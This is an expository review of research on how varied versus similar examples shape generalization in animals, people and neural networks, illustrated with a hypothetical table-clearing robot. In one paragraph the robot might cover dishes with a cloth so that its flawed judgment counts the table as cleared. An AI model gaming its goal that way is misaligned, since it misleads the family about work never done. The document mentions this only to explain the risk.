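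The order of examples can make their diversity easier to handle. Apostel, Hahn and Rose (2023), in *Jackdaws form categorical prototypes based on experience with category exemplars*, taught two jackdaws to sort images of colored spheres. In some sessions the birds began with the two category prototypes and gradually met less similar images. In others they saw the full range from the start, but never the prototypes. Apostel and colleagues conclude that the birds relied mainly on a general representation of each category even in the sessions without prototypes. With only two birds, the experiment can show that this is possible for jackdaws but not how common it is.

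### Varying what doesn't matter

Variety helps most clearly in experiments that keep the pattern to be learned constant and vary something else. Gómez (2002), in *Variability and Detection of Invariant Structure*, had adults listen to strings of three made-up words. The first word always determined the third, while the middle word was irrelevant and came from a set of 2, 6, 12 or 24. Adults learned the link between the outer words well only with the set of 24. Infants of 18 months, who heard sets of 3, 12 or 24, also needed the largest one.

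This result is surprising if one thinks of variety as noise, because the strings with 24 middle words were the least predictable from one word to the next. With only two middle words, learners can pick up which words tend to be neighbors, and they seem to look no further. With 24, the neighbors are of little use, and the relation between the outer words is the only dependable pattern left. The improvement was not gradual, since going from 2 middle words to 12 helped learners little.

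Varying a feature that is irrelevant to the task can also change what people learn to see. In *Variability in Training Unlocks Generalization in Visual Perceptual Learning through Invariant Representations*, Manenti and colleagues (2023) trained people to judge the tilt of striped patterns. Such practice often helps only with the trained pattern in the trained part of the visual field. When the width of the stripes varied during training, people could apply what they had learned to new patterns and locations, and they learned the original task just as well. The researchers then trained artificial neural networks on the same task. With varied input, the networks developed an internal response to tilt that changed little with stripe width, and the less it changed, the better they generalized. This is a possible mechanism, but it doesn't show that the human visual system changes in the same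 way.

Such gains can be difficult to interpret, as a study using pictures of everyday objects shows. In *The Transfer of Object Learning after Training with Multiple Exemplars*, Baeck, Maes and colleagues (2016) showed 44 people very brief images and asked them to name the object. Each person practiced with one picture each of 20 objects, such as an umbrella, and with four different pictures each of another 20. Each training run had 80 trials in both conditions, so a person saw the single picture four times as often as any one of the four. On the fourth day, Baeck and colleagues measured how long an image had to stay on screen before people could name the object.

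After training with one picture, people needed longer to recognize a new picture of the same object than the familiar one. After training with four, there was no reliable difference. Baeck and colleagues call this greater transfer, and their statistical test passed the stricter threshold they had set because they added participants partway through. But the gap could have closed either because people recognized new pictures faster or because they had learned the trained ones less well. Overall, they did slightly but not reliably better in the one-picture condition. In both conditions, new pictures of trained objects were no easier to recognize than pictures of new objects, which suggests that people had mostly got better at recognizing briefly shown images in general. The total improvement was only about 8 milliseconds, less than one step of the timer.

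A study of toddlers separates the effect of spread from that of number more clearly. As Gorman describes it, Perry and colleagues (2010) taught toddlers the names of new objects in nine play sessions over nine weeks. Every toddler saw three examples per category. One group saw the three that adults had rated most similar, and the other saw the three rated least similar. All the toddlers learned the names of the training objects, but those who saw dissimilar examples were better at applying the names to new objects.

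The two groups also learned different general rules about naming. Shape is a good guide to the names of solid objects but a poor one to the names of substances such as sand, which take whatever shape they fall into. The infants who saw varied examples relied on shape for new solid things but not for non-solid ones, while those who saw similar examples tended to rely on it for both. Seeing similar examples therefore made infants too cautious in extending individual names, but also led them to apply the shape rule too broadly.

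### When more examples make a category narrower

The right answer in Perry's experiment was a broad category, but when the right answer is narrow, a learner needs examples that show this. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, showed adults and preschool children examples of a made-up word and asked what else it applied to. After seeing one Dalmatian, people often extended the word to other dogs. After three Dalmatians, they mostly kept it for Dalmatians, and after three dogs of different breeds, they extended it to dogs in general. The size principle predicts this pattern if the examples come from the category itself.

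In *Sensitivity to Sampling in Bayesian Word Learning* (2007), Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether it matters who chooses the examples. Sometimes a teacher who knew the word picked all three. In other cases the learner picked two of them and asked whether the word applied. Learners narrowed the meaning more when the teacher had chosen, even though the examples were of the same kinds. They seemed to reason that a teacher who meant "dog" would be unlikely to pick three Dalmatians, while their own choice of Dalmatians was no evidence for the narrower meaning.

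Spencer, Perone, Smith and Samuelson (2011) challenged the result in *Learning Words in Space and Time*. Xu and Tenenbaum had laid out the three examples side by side, where people could compare them and notice spots or other fine details. When Spencer and colleagues showed adults the examples one after another, the narrowing disappeared. If the narrowing depended on seeing the examples together, it might come from visual comparison rather than from reasoning about how someone chose them. It would also do little to help a child, who usually sees dogs one at a time.

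Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, tried to resolve the conflict between the two earlier studies with 12 experiments on 600 people. They changed the features that differed between the studies one by one, and reproduced both results. The narrowing still occurred when the examples appeared one after another, but it depended on whether people answered about a single example before or after answering about three. Lewis and Frank suggest that people treat the experiment as a conversation. Someone who has just answered a question about one Dalmatian, and then sees three, may wonder why two more were added.

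The effect is real, but people's answers depend on more than the examples they see. This helps when one person teaches another, because the teacher can rely on some cooperation. It is less reassuring for the family, because their robot may not share a dinner guest's sense of how people take photographs.

Timing can matter too, even if it doesn't explain the dispute over Dalmatians. In *Temporal dynamics of categorization*, Vlach and Kalish (2014) showed 149 students a set of invented creatures with distinctive heads, bodies, ears, hands and feet. Every relevant feature appeared equally often, but some recurred in consecutive trials and others only after four trials with different creatures or features. Students tested immediately tended to choose new creatures with the features from consecutive trials. After a delay of a few minutes, they tended to prefer the spaced-out features, until they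 had forgotten too much to choose well. The students treated the features they could most easily remember as defining the category. Elimination and the size principle would predict no preference, since the evidence for both sets of features was equal.

### When variety makes a category wider

Several studies have taught people a compact category and a spread-out one, then shown them an item that lies between the two. Gorman reports that Cohen and colleagues (2001) found people were much more likely to put this item into the spread-out category, both when that category had more examples than the other and when each had three. Hahn and colleagues (2005) added the option to answer "neither". People who had learned a more variable category extended it further in every direction, including where no other category competed for the item. They were also worse at recognizing which items they had seen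 before.

Learners may respond to how varied the examples seem as well as how varied they are. Sakamoto and colleagues (2008) taught people two categories of lines that varied equally in length. They showed one category in order of length, with small steps between lines, and the other in random order, with big jumps. People more often assigned a line whose length fell between the two categories to the one they had seen in random order. Ram, Grinfeld and Liberman (2024), in *Anticipated variability increases generalization of predictive learning*, found that people also generalized more broadly when instructions led them to expect more variable situations, or when they expected to use what they had learned further in the future.

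Varied examples do not always lead people to generalize more widely. *Modeling the Category Variability Effect in an Exemplar-Similarity Framework* describes an experiment in which 43 people learned one variable and one compact category of geometrical figures. The researchers had optimized the test items to reveal whether people took variability into account, but most participants did not favor the variable category. Gorman lists two other studies with doubtful or contrary results. An average effect in a large group can come from a minority who respond strongly to variability, so a teacher cannot use it to predict what a particular learner will do.

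Three Dalmatians narrow generalization because they add to the number of examples without extending their range, while examples from three breeds widen it by extending the range. The size principle predicts both effects, and Hosch's results on heterogeneity fit the second. These results don't show that people carry out the calculation, because a learner who judges new items by their similarity to remembered ones would also generalize more widely after seeing varied examples.

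### Learners who cannot see the common structure

Varied examples help only those who can find what the examples share. *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (Gick and Holyoak, 1983) studied this with a medical puzzle. A doctor must destroy a tumor with rays, but rays strong enough to do so will also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions. People first read a story with the same structure, such as one about a general who splits up his army and attacks a fortress along several roads. Many did not connect the story with the puzzle on their own. Those who read two such stories and described how they were alike solved the puzzle more often than those who read only one. Nothing in a single story shows that the solution depends on converging from several directions rather than on having an army.

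Gick and Holyoak also found that people did better on the puzzle if their descriptions had captured the idea of convergence. Some people who read two stories described vaguer similarities, such as both having a hero with a problem, and the second story helped them less.

Braithwaite and Goldstone (2015) found that varied examples can hinder people who miss the structure the examples share. According to Gorman, they taught sampling with replacement, the kind of probability problem in which someone can choose the same object more than once. Some people studied examples with the same kind of setting, such as people choosing objects, and others studied examples with different settings. People who already knew something about the topic learned more from the varied examples, while beginners learned more from the similar ones. In a second experiment, a short introductory lesson was enough to make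 varied examples the better choice. Because Braithwaite and Goldstone gave only some people the lesson, prior knowledge itself seems to have made the difference, not just some other trait of the people who had it.

Physical skills show a similar split. Del Rey and colleagues (1982) trained athletes and non-athletes on a timing task and tested them at new speeds. Athletes did best after varied practice, and non-athletes after practice at one speed. But varied practice can help young children too. Kerr and Booth (1978) had blindfolded children throw beanbags at a target three feet away, or at targets two and four feet away. Twelve weeks later, all the children threw from three feet. Those who had practiced at two and four feet did better than those who had practiced only at three, and the advantage was greater among the 8-year-olds than the 12-year-olds.

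That result is remarkable because the children with varied practice did better than the others on the exact task the others had repeated, but it has been hard to reproduce. Willey and Liu (2018) ran a similar experiment with adults, who practiced throwing from either seven feet or both five and nine feet. After 20 sessions of 60 throws, the varied group was better at distances new to both groups, but not at seven feet. Gorman adds that few researchers test varied learners on the task the other group practiced, and wonders whether journals have tended to publish only the successes. Many other studies of motor learning have found that varied practice has no benefit or even does harm.

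### From categories to goals

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the correct answer in advance. Most measured how well people learned it but did not test which of several plausible rules they had learned. A student who misclassifies a pattern of dots usually still has only a vague idea of the category. The robot that looks for wooden tables in morning light has instead learned a precise but wrong rule that fits all its examples. The experiments with Gómez's strings and infants' bias toward shape come closer to the robot's problem, because learners could follow a tempting wrong pattern and the researchers could see whether they did.

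People also bring knowledge that the examples don't contain. They know what an M looks like, that teachers choose examples for a reason, and that a psychologist's questions usually have a point. A machine may lack this knowledge, or have a version of it that fails in unexpected cases. The number 24 in Gómez's experiment and the nutcrackers' 128 are specific to those learners and tasks, so they can't be used to estimate how many photographs a robot needs. The distinction between varying irrelevant features and making the intended property unclear is more likely to apply to machines.

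A classification test is also less demanding than pursuing a goal. In a test, the researcher chooses the items and the learner only has to accept or reject them, whereas an agent with a goal looks for situations that satisfy it. Suppose a learner judges uncleared tables correctly except for the one in a hundred where the dishes are hidden under a cloth, which it accepts as cleared. It would be right 99% of the time on a random selection of uncleared tables. But if covering dishes is easier than washing them, a robot that acts on the same judgment could cover them every evening.

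## Whether stored examples are enough to generalize

A learner can store all its examples, never work out what they have in common, and still judge new cases correctly. Memorizing therefore doesn't always prevent generalizing, as it did for the robot that stored one photograph and rejected every other table. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether people generalize this way, and the models they built to settle the question also help explain which features neural networks copy.

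### Prototypes, exemplars and rules

In a prototype model, the learner averages the examples of a category and compares each new item with the average. Posner and Keele found that people readily classify a prototype they have never seen, which seemed to support this model. In 1978 Medin and Schaffer proposed an exemplar model, in which the learner stores each example separately and compares a new item with all of them. Nosofsky generalized it in 1986. In a rule model, the learner applies a rule such as "no dishes", ignoring overall similarity and considering only the few features in the rule.

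The prototype and exemplar models usually share one formula for the similarity between a new item x and a stored item y:

s(x, y) = exp(−c × Σ w_m |x_m − y_m|)

Here |x_m − y_m| is the difference between the items on feature m, which is 0 or 1 for a yes-or-no feature. The attention weight w_m sets how much that difference counts, and the weights add up to 1. The sensitivity c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. For each category, an exemplar model adds up the new item's similarities to all stored members. The probability of answering "A" is A's total divided by the combined total for A and B.

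Suppose the robot has stored four photographs. Two show cleared tables in the morning, one wooden and one glass, and two show uncleared tables in the evening, also one wooden and one glass. The robot now sees a cleared wooden table in the evening. If c is 5 and the weights are 0.8 for the dishes and 0.1 each for the light and the material, the new table is at distances of 0.1 and 0.2 from the stored cleared tables, so its similarities to them are 0.61 and 0.37. Its similarities to the uncleared tables are only about 0.02 and 0.01. The robot therefore answers "cleared" with 97% probability.

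| Attention weights (dishes, light, material) | "Cleared", four stored photographs | "Cleared", after adding a cleared glass table in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 97% | 98% |
| Equal | 50% | 65% |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 3% | 39% |

The robot's memory is the same in all three rows, and it would classify its four original photographs correctly at least 96% of the time with any of these weights. Whether it copies the light depends on the weights, which the original photographs don't determine. The fifth photograph helps in every row because it adds a cleared table at least as similar to the new table as any cleared table the robot had already stored. Varied examples can therefore improve generalization even in a learner that never extracts a rule.

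### Do people move from averages to memories?

Prototype and exemplar models often classify items the same way, so psychologists look for cases where they differ. One such case is an exception, an item that belongs to one category but looks more like the other. A prototype model that weights all features equally misclassifies the exception because the item is closer to the other category's average. An exemplar model can classify it correctly if the learner remembers it distinctly.

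In *Prototypes in the Mist*, Smith and Minda (1998) tracked how students learned categories that contained exceptions. Students sorted 14 made-up words, such as "gafuzi", into two groups and got feedback on each answer. In one version, each group had an exception that shared five of its six letters with the other group's prototype. For more than 200 trials, students put the exceptions in the wrong group about as reliably as they put ordinary words in the right one, despite repeated correction. Over the first 168 trials, the prototype model fitted their answers better, with an average error of 0.47 against the exemplar model's 0.56. By the last 168 of 560 trials, students had largely mastered the exceptions, and the exemplar model fitted better, with an error of 0.30 against 0.65.

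Smith and Minda concluded that people begin with something like an average of the examples and come to rely on memorized examples as they see the same few items repeatedly. This is the reverse of the common view that learners memorize first and understand later. With small categories of four words each, however, the prototype model, which assumes people use an average, did no better at any stage than the model based on memorized examples. Those words were also shorter and the two categories overlapped more, so the number of examples may not be the only reason for the different result.

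Nosofsky and Zaki replied in 2002 that stored examples alone can produce the early pattern, if people choose the likelier category more consistently than the similarity formula implies. *Are there representational shifts during category learning?* (2002) tracked individual learners in another experiment and found that they differed in how they classified new items as they learned.

A second kind of evidence concerns items close to the prototype, the average of the examples. *Categorization*, a review of animal research, explains that a new item can be arbitrarily close to an average but cannot be close to every stored example at once. A steep rise in acceptance as items approach the prototype therefore seems to favor averaging. But Zaki (2007) found that people also learn during the test itself, which makes such a rise weaker evidence about what they had stored beforehand.

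The question is still open. *Linking Subclinical Autistic Traits and Perceptual Category Learning*, a 2025 study, fitted a mixture of the prototype and exemplar models to people's answers. People seemed to use the two strategies about equally at first and to rely less on prototypes as training continued. But Hutchinson, Little and Osth (2026), in *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory*, show why it is risky to infer a change in strategy from a change in how well each model fits. They reanalyzed a 2024 experiment by Devraj, Griffiths and Zhang, in which some people saw each new word often at first and then less and less often. As the gaps grew, accuracy fell and the exemplar model lost much of its advantage. Devraj and colleagues had inferred that people were falling back on prototypes.

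Hutchinson and colleagues kept the exemplar model but let each memory fade by multiplying its similarity by j^(−β), where j is the number of trials since the item last appeared and β is the rate of forgetting. With the same settings, this model reproduced both the falling accuracy and the rising accuracy of people who saw all the words equally often. A mixture of prototypes and exemplars fitted no better, despite having more adjustable parameters. The two models' predictions differ mainly on exceptions, so forgetting the exceptions looks just like switching to prototypes. Hutchinson and colleagues consider the forgetting explanation simpler but acknowledge that the data do not rule out a switch to prototypes.

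### Generalizing without trying to

People can pick up a category even when they are only trying to remember individual cases. In *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events*, Houser, Resnick and Zeithamova (2024) showed 71 students eight cartoon animals, each with its own background scene, and asked them to memorize the pairs. Four scenes were forests and four were mountains, but nobody told the students that this mattered. Most animals differed from one another in four of their eight features, whether or not they belonged to the same category, so appearance alone did not reveal the categories.

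After 200 trials, the students picked the right scene for an animal 64% of the time. When they were wrong, they were no more likely to choose another scene of the right type than either of the two scenes of the wrong type. They seemed to have learned particular scenes rather than the types "forest" and "mountains". Yet in a surprise test, they guessed the habitat of new animals correctly 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. They also did better on the unseen prototypes than on the animals they had studied.

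The effect was modest, but it was larger in a second experiment with 135 students and different animals. There, students who had memorized pairs scored 72% on the habitat test, and those who had practiced sorting the animals with feedback scored 75%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the first experiment, the prototype model best described 58% of students and the exemplar model 20%. Because of the dispute about forgetting, those percentages are less certain than the finding that students who memorized pairs generalized.

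Memory researchers have reached a similar compromise. In *How do we generalize?* (2021), Taylor, Cortese and colleagues tried to decide whether people merge experiences into a summary or keep them separate and combine them only when a new case requires it. They ended up agreeing that both probably happen, and they warn against inferring the mechanism from a correct answer.

They also describe evidence that rules can help people generalize where similarity cannot. Casale and colleagues (2012) trained people to classify stimuli from one range and tested them on stimuli from another. People extended the boundary between the categories to the new range when it was easy to put into words, but failed to when it was not. A learner that relies on similar stored examples has little basis for classifying a new case that is unlike all of them.

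The similarity formula also requires a list of features, and people may not have the right one. *Revisiting Wittgenstein's puzzle* (Jung and Hummel, 2015) discusses categories defined by relations between a circle and a square. In one category, the circle was typically larger, darker, higher and in front, but each example broke this pattern in one respect, so no single relation held throughout. People easily learn categories with this structure when they consist of ordinary features, but about half never mastered the relational version. In an earlier experiment, Jung and Hummel kept the pictures and the correct answers but asked people which shape was "winning". People then learned much faster, apparently because the question gave them a feature that all the examples shared.

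### Separating two biases in machines

In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) turned experiments of this kind into a test for machine learning. They separate two inductive biases. Feature-level bias is a preference for one feature over another when both predict the label equally well. Exemplar bias is a tendency to use features that the label does not require.

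The test has three training conditions. For the robot, the relevant feature would be the dishes, and the distractor would be the light. After each condition, the robot has to classify a cleared table in the evening, a combination it has never seen. The last column shows the result of the similarity formula with equal attention to both features, c = 5, and equal numbers of cleared and uncleared examples.

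| Condition | Cleared tables in training | Uncleared tables in training | Learner that uses the simplest sufficient rule | Exemplar model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Morning | Evening | Right only if it picks the dishes | 50% correct |
| Zero shot | Morning | Morning | Right | 92% correct |
| Partial exposure | Morning | Half morning, half evening | Right | 65% correct |

In partial exposure, uncleared tables appear in both kinds of light, so a rule learner can tell that the light does not decide the label. An exemplar learner instead acquires memories of uncleared evening tables, which the test picture resembles. Two formulas turn this difference into measurements, with every accuracy taken on the unseen combination:

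Feature-level bias = accuracy after cue conflict − 0.5

Exemplar-versus-rule propensity = accuracy after zero shot − accuracy after partial exposure

A positive feature-level bias means the learner favors the relevant feature, and a negative one means it favors the distractor. The second measure is 0 for a pure rule learner and 0.27 for the exemplar model in the table.

Dasgupta and colleagues first tested simple learners on points in a plane. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features, scored zero on the second measure. Gaussian processes, which predict a label from a point's similarity to the training points, scored high, and even higher when similarity fell more quickly with distance. Neural networks scored in between. Widening a small network made it more exemplar-based, while rearranging the same number of units into more layers made little difference.

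The effect was stronger with real text. A small network learned to tell positive from negative film reviews, with the presence of the word "film" as the distractor. After cue conflict training, it correctly classified only 19.7% of reviews with the unseen combination, a feature-level bias of about −0.3, so it had mostly learned to look for the word. After zero shot training, accuracy was 84%, even though the network had never seen "film" in training. After partial exposure, accuracy was only 30.1%, giving an exemplar-versus-rule propensity of 0.54.

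For images, the researchers trained networks of many sizes on pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities. The networks were somewhat exemplar-based even when both attributes were equally easy to learn, and this time size made no difference. This tendency matters in practice for blond men, who are rare in the dataset. Networks that learned to recognize men classified blond men correctly 75% of the time if the training set contained no blond people, but only 60% if it included blond women.

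The more varied training set gave the worse result because only one class had the added variety. Blond hair appeared only among women, just as evening light appears only among uncleared tables in partial exposure. The family could cause the same problem by photographing its uncleared table at all hours and its cleared table only before work.

### Why the same correlation can teach different things

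Engineers often summarize a confounded feature by its correlation with the label, but this number does not show which combinations are missing. Let π₀ be the share of uncleared tables photographed in the evening and π₁ the share of cleared ones. With equally many tables of each kind, the correlation between evening light and an uncleared table is

ρ = α / √(β(1 − β)), where α = (π₀ − π₁)/2 and β = (π₀ + π₁)/2

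Partial exposure has π₀ = 0.5 and π₁ = 0, which gives a correlation of 0.58. Dasgupta and colleagues compared it with a dataset in which π₀ = 0.825 and π₁ = 0.25, which gives 0.58 as well. With 200 tables of each kind, the two datasets would look like this:

| Dataset | Cleared, morning | Cleared, evening | Uncleared, morning | Uncleared, evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial exposure | 200 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
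| Same correlation | 150 | 50 | 35 | 165 |

In the celebrity photographs, networks trained on the second kind of dataset did about as well as after zero shot. Dasgupta and colleagues take this as evidence that exemplar bias is more than sensitivity to correlation. A simpler reason for the difference is that the second dataset also contains examples of the combination being tested. The similarity formula gives 82% for a cleared evening table with that dataset, compared with 65% after partial exposure. Either way, a family that wants to improve its photographs should list the combinations it has and add the missing ones, because lowering the overall correlation may still leave out the combination that matters.

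### Which of two equally good features wins

The protocol measures feature-level bias but doesn't explain it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) offered an explanation by distinguishing a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). The researchers generated artificial data with two features and made one more available by multiplying its contribution to the input.

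When both features predicted the label 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less predictive. Adding layers strengthened this bias, while linear models showed little of it. A mathematical analysis of very wide two-layer networks found that those with ReLUs, a common nonlinear unit, rely more on the feature with the larger product a × μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is a number that rises with its predictivity. Linear networks have no such bias. The analysis uses several approximations, but its results match the experiments.

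Size has a similar effect in pictures. Networks that could classify an image by the color of either a circle or a square tended to use whichever shape was larger. In photographs of birds against land or water, networks relied on the background more than was justified by how well it predicted the label. They were better at recognizing birds on misleading backgrounds when Hermann and colleagues enlarged the bird or removed patches or color from the background.

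Morning light changes nearly every pixel of the family's photographs, while a fork changes very few. In the similarity formula, amplifying a feature would have the same effect as raising its attention weight, so a feature's availability is one plausible source of the weights that made the robot copy the light. Besides varying the light, the family could make it less conspicuous, for instance by evening out the brightness of the pictures.

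### Examples in the prompt and in the weights

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, can use examples in two ways. Training can store information from them in the weights, the network's adjustable numbers, or a user can put them in the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) found that transformers trained on artificial data generalized from the weights in a more rule-based way, but generalized from the prompt largely by similarity to the examples.

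Transformers trained on natural language, by contrast, generalized from the prompt in a markedly rule-based way, and larger models did so more. Chan and colleagues suspected that language encourages this because its structure often depends on a few features at a time. Transformers they trained on artificial data with that kind of structure also became more rule-based. The same examples in a prompt can therefore lead a model to copy or to apply a rule, depending on what it learned earlier.

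Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave pretrained models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, which is further training of the weights. The models could often generalize more flexibly from the prompt, though fine-tuning did better than earlier work had suggested on some reversals, such as inferring "B is the child of A" from "A is the parent of B". They propose having a model draw inferences from the material in its prompt and adding them to the fine-tuning data, which would add diversity without requiring new facts.

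*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite ranking in tests on artificial languages with exact grammars. When tested on new strings from the language they had learned, most models did better after fine-tuning than with up to 32 examples in the prompt. The two results are compatible because recognizing more strings of a familiar kind is a different task from drawing a new inference.

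A transformer can also change its strategy as it trains. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), some networks generalized for part of their training and then memorized the training set, much as Smith and Minda believed their students had done.

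## Neural networks trained on few or many different tasks

A million training examples can come from ten tasks or from ten thousand. To find out how much this matters, researchers have trained small transformers from scratch on a fixed amount of data and changed only the number of distinct tasks. They want the network to learn a general skill, such as following any instruction of a certain type, so each task is one example of that skill. In this section, "number" therefore means the number of tasks, not the number of examples of each task.

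### Rewriting strings

Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, trained networks to apply a given replacement rule to a string of letters at the first place where the rule fits. For instance, the rule "ate → um" turns "plate" into "plum". They trained each network on a million examples, then tested it on 100,000 examples with new rules.

Networks trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, even though they had more than 3,000 examples of each rule. Accuracy rose abruptly at around 400 rules. With 1,000 rules or more, the networks always generalized, even when there were so many rules that each had only a handful of examples.

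In a second version, some rules did not fit the string, and the correct answer in those cases was to leave it unchanged. Networks trained on few rules copied the input every time. They were right only when the rule did not fit, so they would have scored perfectly on a test made up only of rules that did not fit.

In these experiments every rule had the same number of examples, which is rarely true of real data. In *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024), Zhang, Wang and Charton let a few of 1,000 rules supply most of the examples, and accuracy on new rules fell steeply. They explain that more than half of the rules had become so rare that the network was in effect learning from fewer than 500. With 10,000 rules or more, the imbalance did little harm.

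They also varied how often the text to be replaced appeared in the training strings, using either a fixed number of times or a mixture of numbers. In each test string, it appeared between 1 and 20 times. The table gives the accuracy on new rules.

| Times the text appeared in a training string | 200 rules | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 41% | 71% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 71% | 88% |
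| 15 | 0% | 0% | 59% | 84% |
| 20 | 0% | 7% | 28% | 73% |
| 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 | 0% | 62% | 94% | 94% |

Networks trained on 1,000 rules with varied strings did better than networks trained on 2,000 rules with any fixed number of appearances. Varied strings could therefore make up for having fewer rules, but they did not help networks trained on only 200.

Diversity among the rules mattered even more. Zhang and colleagues restricted the rules to repeated letters (aaabbbccc), repeated blocks (abcabc) or blocks followed by their mirror image (abccba). Networks trained on highly repetitive rules of one type could apply equally repetitive new rules, but scored zero on less repetitive ones. Training on both repeated letters and repeated blocks did not help. But networks trained on all three types could apply less repetitive rules, and even unrestricted ones, if they had seen more than 500 rules.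 This may be because repeated letters and repeated blocks always place a letter or block before an exact copy of itself, and only the mirrored blocks break this pattern.

Larger networks already trained on ordinary text showed a similar benefit. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2, a language model with seven billion parameters, to replace a word in a sentence and encrypt the replacement by shifting its letters along the alphabet. After training on few different instructions, it handled only the sentences that needed no change. In *Only-IF* (2024), Zhang, Wang and Charton fine-tuned another language model, Mistral-7B, on 50,000 examples of algebraic rules such as a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b). The more rules these examples covered, the better the model applied new ones.

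They also trained a specialist, which had to apply a fixed set of rules to more complicated expressions than those in its training data. Adding examples of other rules helped at first, but the total number of examples was fixed, so adding more eventually left too few examples of the specialist's own rules. The best mixture therefore depends on how broad the intended skill is.

### Looking up the answer or working it out

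String rewriting shows that a network has failed to generalize but not what it has learned instead. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses a problem for which the answers of a perfect memorizer and a perfect generalizer can be calculated exactly.

Each task is a hidden list of eight coefficients, w. The prompt contains up to 16 pairs of an input x and a number y, where y = w·x plus random noise. For each new x, the network must predict y from the earlier pairs. Researchers call this in-context learning. Deployed language models also learn from examples in their prompts, but nobody can list the tasks in their training data.

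Raventós and colleagues drew M lists of coefficients at random and reused them throughout training, with new inputs and new noise each time. No prompt ever came up twice, so the network could memorize only the tasks. The memorizing predictor assumes that these M tasks are the only ones that exist. It estimates the coefficients as a weighted average of the stored lists:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, where pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

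Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and the better a stored task fits the pairs in the prompt, the more weight it gets. This closely resembles an exemplar model, with stored tasks in place of stored items. The generalizing predictor assumes that the coefficients could be any numbers drawn from a bell curve, and calculates them directly from the prompt:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X contains the inputs seen so far, y contains the corresponding numbers, and I is the identity matrix. This is ridge regression, a standard way to fit a line while pulling the estimates slightly toward zero.

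Suppose a task has only one coefficient, the noise variance is 0.25, and the stored tasks have coefficients of 1 and 3. A new task has a coefficient of 1.8, and the prompt gives y as 1.8 when x is 1 and 3.6 when x is 2. The memorizing predictor puts more than 99.9% of the weight on the stored task with a coefficient of 1, so it predicts 10 when x is 10. Ridge regression estimates a coefficient of 1.71 and predicts 17.1, close to the correct answer of 18. More pairs would bring ridge regression closer to 1.8, but the memorizing predictor would only put even more weight on 1. If the new task's coefficient were 1, the memorizing predictor would be almost exactly right after two noiseless pairs, while ridge regression would estimate 0.95.

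With up to about 64 training tasks, the network performed like the memorizing predictor, so it did as well as possible on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved toward ridge regression. It then did much better on new tasks than the memorizing predictor would have, but slightly worse on its training tasks than it could have.

Raventós and colleagues looked for a threshold by adding more prompts for each task without adding tasks. With 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, the extra prompts moved the network away from ridge regression and made it worse at new tasks, but with 32,768 or more, they moved it closer and made it better. The threshold therefore lies between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks.

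The threshold depended on the setup. A smaller network reached it between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. In the main experiments, doubling the number of coefficients roughly doubled the threshold. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, lowered the threshold but made the predictions less accurate. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) describes a similar pattern: the error on test tasks rises during training when there are few training tasks and falls steadily when there are many.

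### Why memorizing becomes costly

Experiments with a single task led to one explanation of why networks stop memorizing. In grokking, a network first gets every training example right while doing poorly on new ones, and much later begins to get the new ones right too. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) studied this mainly in networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. A network can memorize the answers or learn a general method, and it memorizes faster. But weight decay favors whichever solution gives confident answers with smaller weights.

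Storing more answers takes larger weights, while the same general method works for any number of sums. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted a critical dataset size at which memorizing and the general method would be equally efficient. To test this, they trained a network on all possible sums until it learned the general method, then continued training it on only some of them. Below a certain number of sums, accuracy on the rest fell to nearly zero. As they predicted, the drop came at the same point regardless of the strength of the weight decay. Removing examples can thus undo a generalization the network has already learned.

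Varma and colleagues also trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums each, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six networks ended up between memorizing and generalizing, one of them with 83% accuracy on new sums. Varma and colleagues point out that their theory is incomplete, because grokking sometimes occurs without weight decay.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, apply a related idea to networks that learn many tasks. They treat training as if a Bayesian learner were weighing up the memorizing and generalizing predictors. After N training steps on D tasks, the logarithm of the odds in favor of memorizing is

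γ N^(1−α) ΔL(D) − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

The part before the minus sign is the evidence from training, where ΔL is how much larger the generalizing predictor's average error on the training tasks is than the other predictor's. The part after the minus sign is the penalty for complexity, where K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate each complexity by compressing the code and data the predictor needs and measuring the size of the resulting file. They fit α, β and γ to the behavior of trained networks.

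Early in training there is little evidence, so the network learns the simpler predictor, which is the one that generalizes. That predictor needs only a formula, while the memorizing predictor has to include every task and gets more complex with each one. But memorizing gives a lower error on the training tasks, and the evidence for it accumulates until it outweighs the added complexity. The network then starts to memorize and gets worse at new tasks, a pattern researchers call transient generalization.

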